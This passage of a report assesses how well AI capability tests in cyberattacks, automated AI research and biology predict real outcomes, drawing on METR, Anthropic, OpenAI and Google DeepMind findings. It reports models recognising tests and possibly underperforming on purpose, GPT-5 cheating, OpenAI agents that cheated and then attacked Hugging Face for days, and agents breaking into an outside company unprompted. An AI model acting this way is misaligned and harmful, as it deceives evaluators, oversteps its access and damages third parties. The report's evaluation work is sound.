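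A single incident cannot establish a rate, and this one happened inside a developer's own testing programme, with an unusual amount of computing power. Companies that suffer an ordinary break-in often do not know whether the attacker used AI. Public records of newly discovered software flaws give a broader sign. METR (2026) found in August that the pace of these discoveries had clearly changed. That change is consistent with the test scores, but the records include flaws found by defenders as well as attackers, and reporting and repairing a flaw makes people safer.

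### AI research: tasks, code and the rate of progress

An entry for AI research is harder to check because faster research is not itself a harm. Evaluators can currently test only whether models that do well on research tasks actually speed up research.

In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported that the best public models usually match or beat skilled people on test tasks in coding and optimisation (making a program run faster or a model learn more efficiently). The models' time horizons, the length of tasks they can complete as measured by how long those tasks take people, have also grown quickly. They did much worse on tasks that require judgement, such as designing new tests of AI.

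AI also writes most of the new code at some companies. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that the share rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% in the company's latest figure. People review this code before Google uses it. One complicated migration of old code took a sixth of the time similar work took a year earlier.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in its own AI progress. Its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and investment in its organisation.

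A simple calculation shows how AI could write most of a company's code and have only a modest effect on its research. Let *c* be the share of researchers' time that goes on coding, and *s* how many times faster AI makes that part. The whole job then speeds up by

1 / (1 − *c* + *c*/*s*)

If coding takes half the time spent on a job and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole job goes only about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the job would go only twice as fast. METR researcher Thomas Kwa similarly argues that faster coding can raise Anthropic's output only by a limited amount if the other work is a strict bottleneck. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions. If a model can also choose experiments and interpret the results, the part that AI cannot speed up gets smaller and the limit on the overall speedup rises.

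Koray Kavukcuoglu, a Google DeepMind executive, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements could both be true. If progress would otherwise have slowed, AI might be a large part of why it stayed steady, as in the case that Anthropic added to its threshold in July. The index is still the better evidence on speed, because it consists of measurements, while the interview gives an executive's view of what caused the gains.

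The figures from Anthropic and OpenAI point more clearly to acceleration.

| Company | What the figures measure | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Internal index of model capability | Steady progress |
| Anthropic | Progress on well-specified tasks | About twice as fast as a year earlier |
| OpenAI | Errors in predicting unseen text | Falling about seven times as fast as in 2022 to 2025 |

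The estimate for Anthropic comes from an 11-week investigation in which METR studied internal data and interviewed staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR credited AI itself with much of the increase. METR takes no payment for this work, but Anthropic had the right to remove confidential details. METR acknowledged that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine the evidence, much of which had more than one plausible reading.

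OpenAI's figures are about *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before, here OpenAI's own code. OpenAI published its record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026, and METR calculated the change in speed in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The improvement should have been slowing down, given the usual relationship between computing power and loss. The acceleration is therefore surprising, but the figures don't show its cause, and researchers may have made an unusually good run of discoveries themselves. The seven-fold figure also cannot be compared with the two-fold figure at Anthropic, because a given fall in loss does not correspond to a fixed amount of useful work.

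Evidence from outside the companies is weaker still. Public competitions record the fastest known way to train certain small models, and AI has contributed to some of the records. In August, METR found no clear acceleration in these records. It called this somewhat puzzling, because researchers had reported in January that a simple method using AI set new records on all five problems they tried. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures of model capability, but noted that these are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers have made a special effort.

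It is also hard to measure how much AI speeds up programmers, whether by experiment or by survey. METR (2026) measured how long open-source developers took over tasks with and without AI. Developers from an earlier study took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less, but neither estimate ruled out a slowdown. METR thinks the true benefit could be much larger, because the experiment left out some of the people and tasks that AI probably helps most. In May, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports gave little evidence of the overall risk, partly because people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up.

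Even a confirmed doubling would not mean that a catastrophe was close. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. An entry that is on the list because of timing should give its warning this way, while the risk is still low.

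### Why tests and outcomes diverge

Many of these gaps have a predictable direction, which helps in reading a new score.

| Difference between the test and the world | Usual effect on the test |
|---|---|
| Hands-on steps are missing | Overstates danger |
| Nobody is defending the target | Overstates danger |
| A computer can check every answer | Overstates danger |
| The testers use a model less well than an attacker would | Understates danger |
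| The model recognises the test | Understates danger in most cases |

Hands-on work matters most in biology. A written question about a failed experiment describes the failure with details chosen by an expert, while a beginner at a bench has to see what is wrong before she can describe it. This gap between the test and the bench is likely to shrink if AI becomes better at watching people work or if laboratories automate more of the work, so testers should not subtract a fixed amount from every future score.

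Active defenders can stop an attack, and they also force an attacker to avoid detection. On a range with no penalty for setting off alarms, a model can try thousands of things quickly, however many alerts it triggers. AISI noted that its earlier ranges lacked both active defenders and such penalties. A test that ended the run after a certain number of alerts would show whether a model could work patiently and trigger few alerts, as a serious attacker would need to.

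Tests that use checkable tasks overstate the danger from automated research because the hard part of research is often deciding what is worth doing. They are less misleading about cyberattacks, because an attacker normally knows at once whether an attempt to get into a system has worked, much as a model in a test does.

The way testers elicit a model's capabilities can make results too low or too high, depending on whose behaviour the test is supposed to predict. AISI's runs cost a few hundred dollars each, and a government could spend thousands of times as much, so results on the range are a minimum for what it could achieve. Expert testers, however, might get more out of a model than a novice in biology could. Hong and colleagues suggest this as one reason why models that beat experts in written tests gave beginners so little help. A company therefore has to decide who it is worried about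 before it can say whether its elicitation was good enough.

A model that recognises a test can hide an ability or behave unusually well. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. The review also found many cases of cheating. METR expected the method to need considerable work as models improved, and it depends on the written reasoning accurately reflecting how the model reached its answers.

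At OpenAI in July, knowing about the test made the agents more dangerous. Some had read about ExploitGym online and expected the grader to check how they found an answer as well as whether it was right. Most had already got the right answer by cheating. They kept attacking Hugging Face for days to satisfy the expected check, but the attacks earned no points because OpenAI's version of the test did not include it.

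Cheating of this kind makes a score hard to interpret. An agent that looks up the answer to a hacking exercise has not shown that it can do the exercise, so the score overstates its skill at that task. But if it had to break through two companies' security to get the answer, the score greatly understates its skill at breaking into computer systems. Evaluators need to review what the model did, because the same score could come from an honest solution, a lucky search or a serious intrusion.

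### Ranking the three entries

Cyber tests have matched real-world outcomes best so far. In 2025 models needed human direction both in tests and in reported attacks, and by the summer of 2026 they could break into real systems without it. The tests also seem to rank models roughly correctly, since models that do better on simulated networks do better on real software. But the tests have not reliably shown how capable a model must be to be dangerous. A model could fail every attempt at a hardened network and still help someone break into a company with weaker defences. The evidence for placing cyber tests first is mainly a handful of attacks that AI companies chose to disclose, and a single case in which AI agents broke into an outside company unprompted.

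AI research ranks second, behind cyber. Rising task scores are consistent with the figures from Anthropic and OpenAI, but not with Google DeepMind's index or the public training records, and most of the evidence that METR found most informative at Anthropic is not public. The tests seem to predict faster coding better than faster progress. If the acceleration at Anthropic continues and independent researchers can trace it to AI, AI research could overtake cyber, because general progress is easier to measure regularly than secret attacks.

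Biology ranks last because models scored above experts, yet the best trial found no significant benefit to novices. But only nine people completed the trial's core tasks, and there is no real attack to compare the written tests with. The trial also provides little evidence about the danger from a trained biologist, who would be better at asking questions and spotting mistakes. The low rank means that the scores are a poor measure of how much models help a beginner. How dangerous current models are in biology is still an open question.
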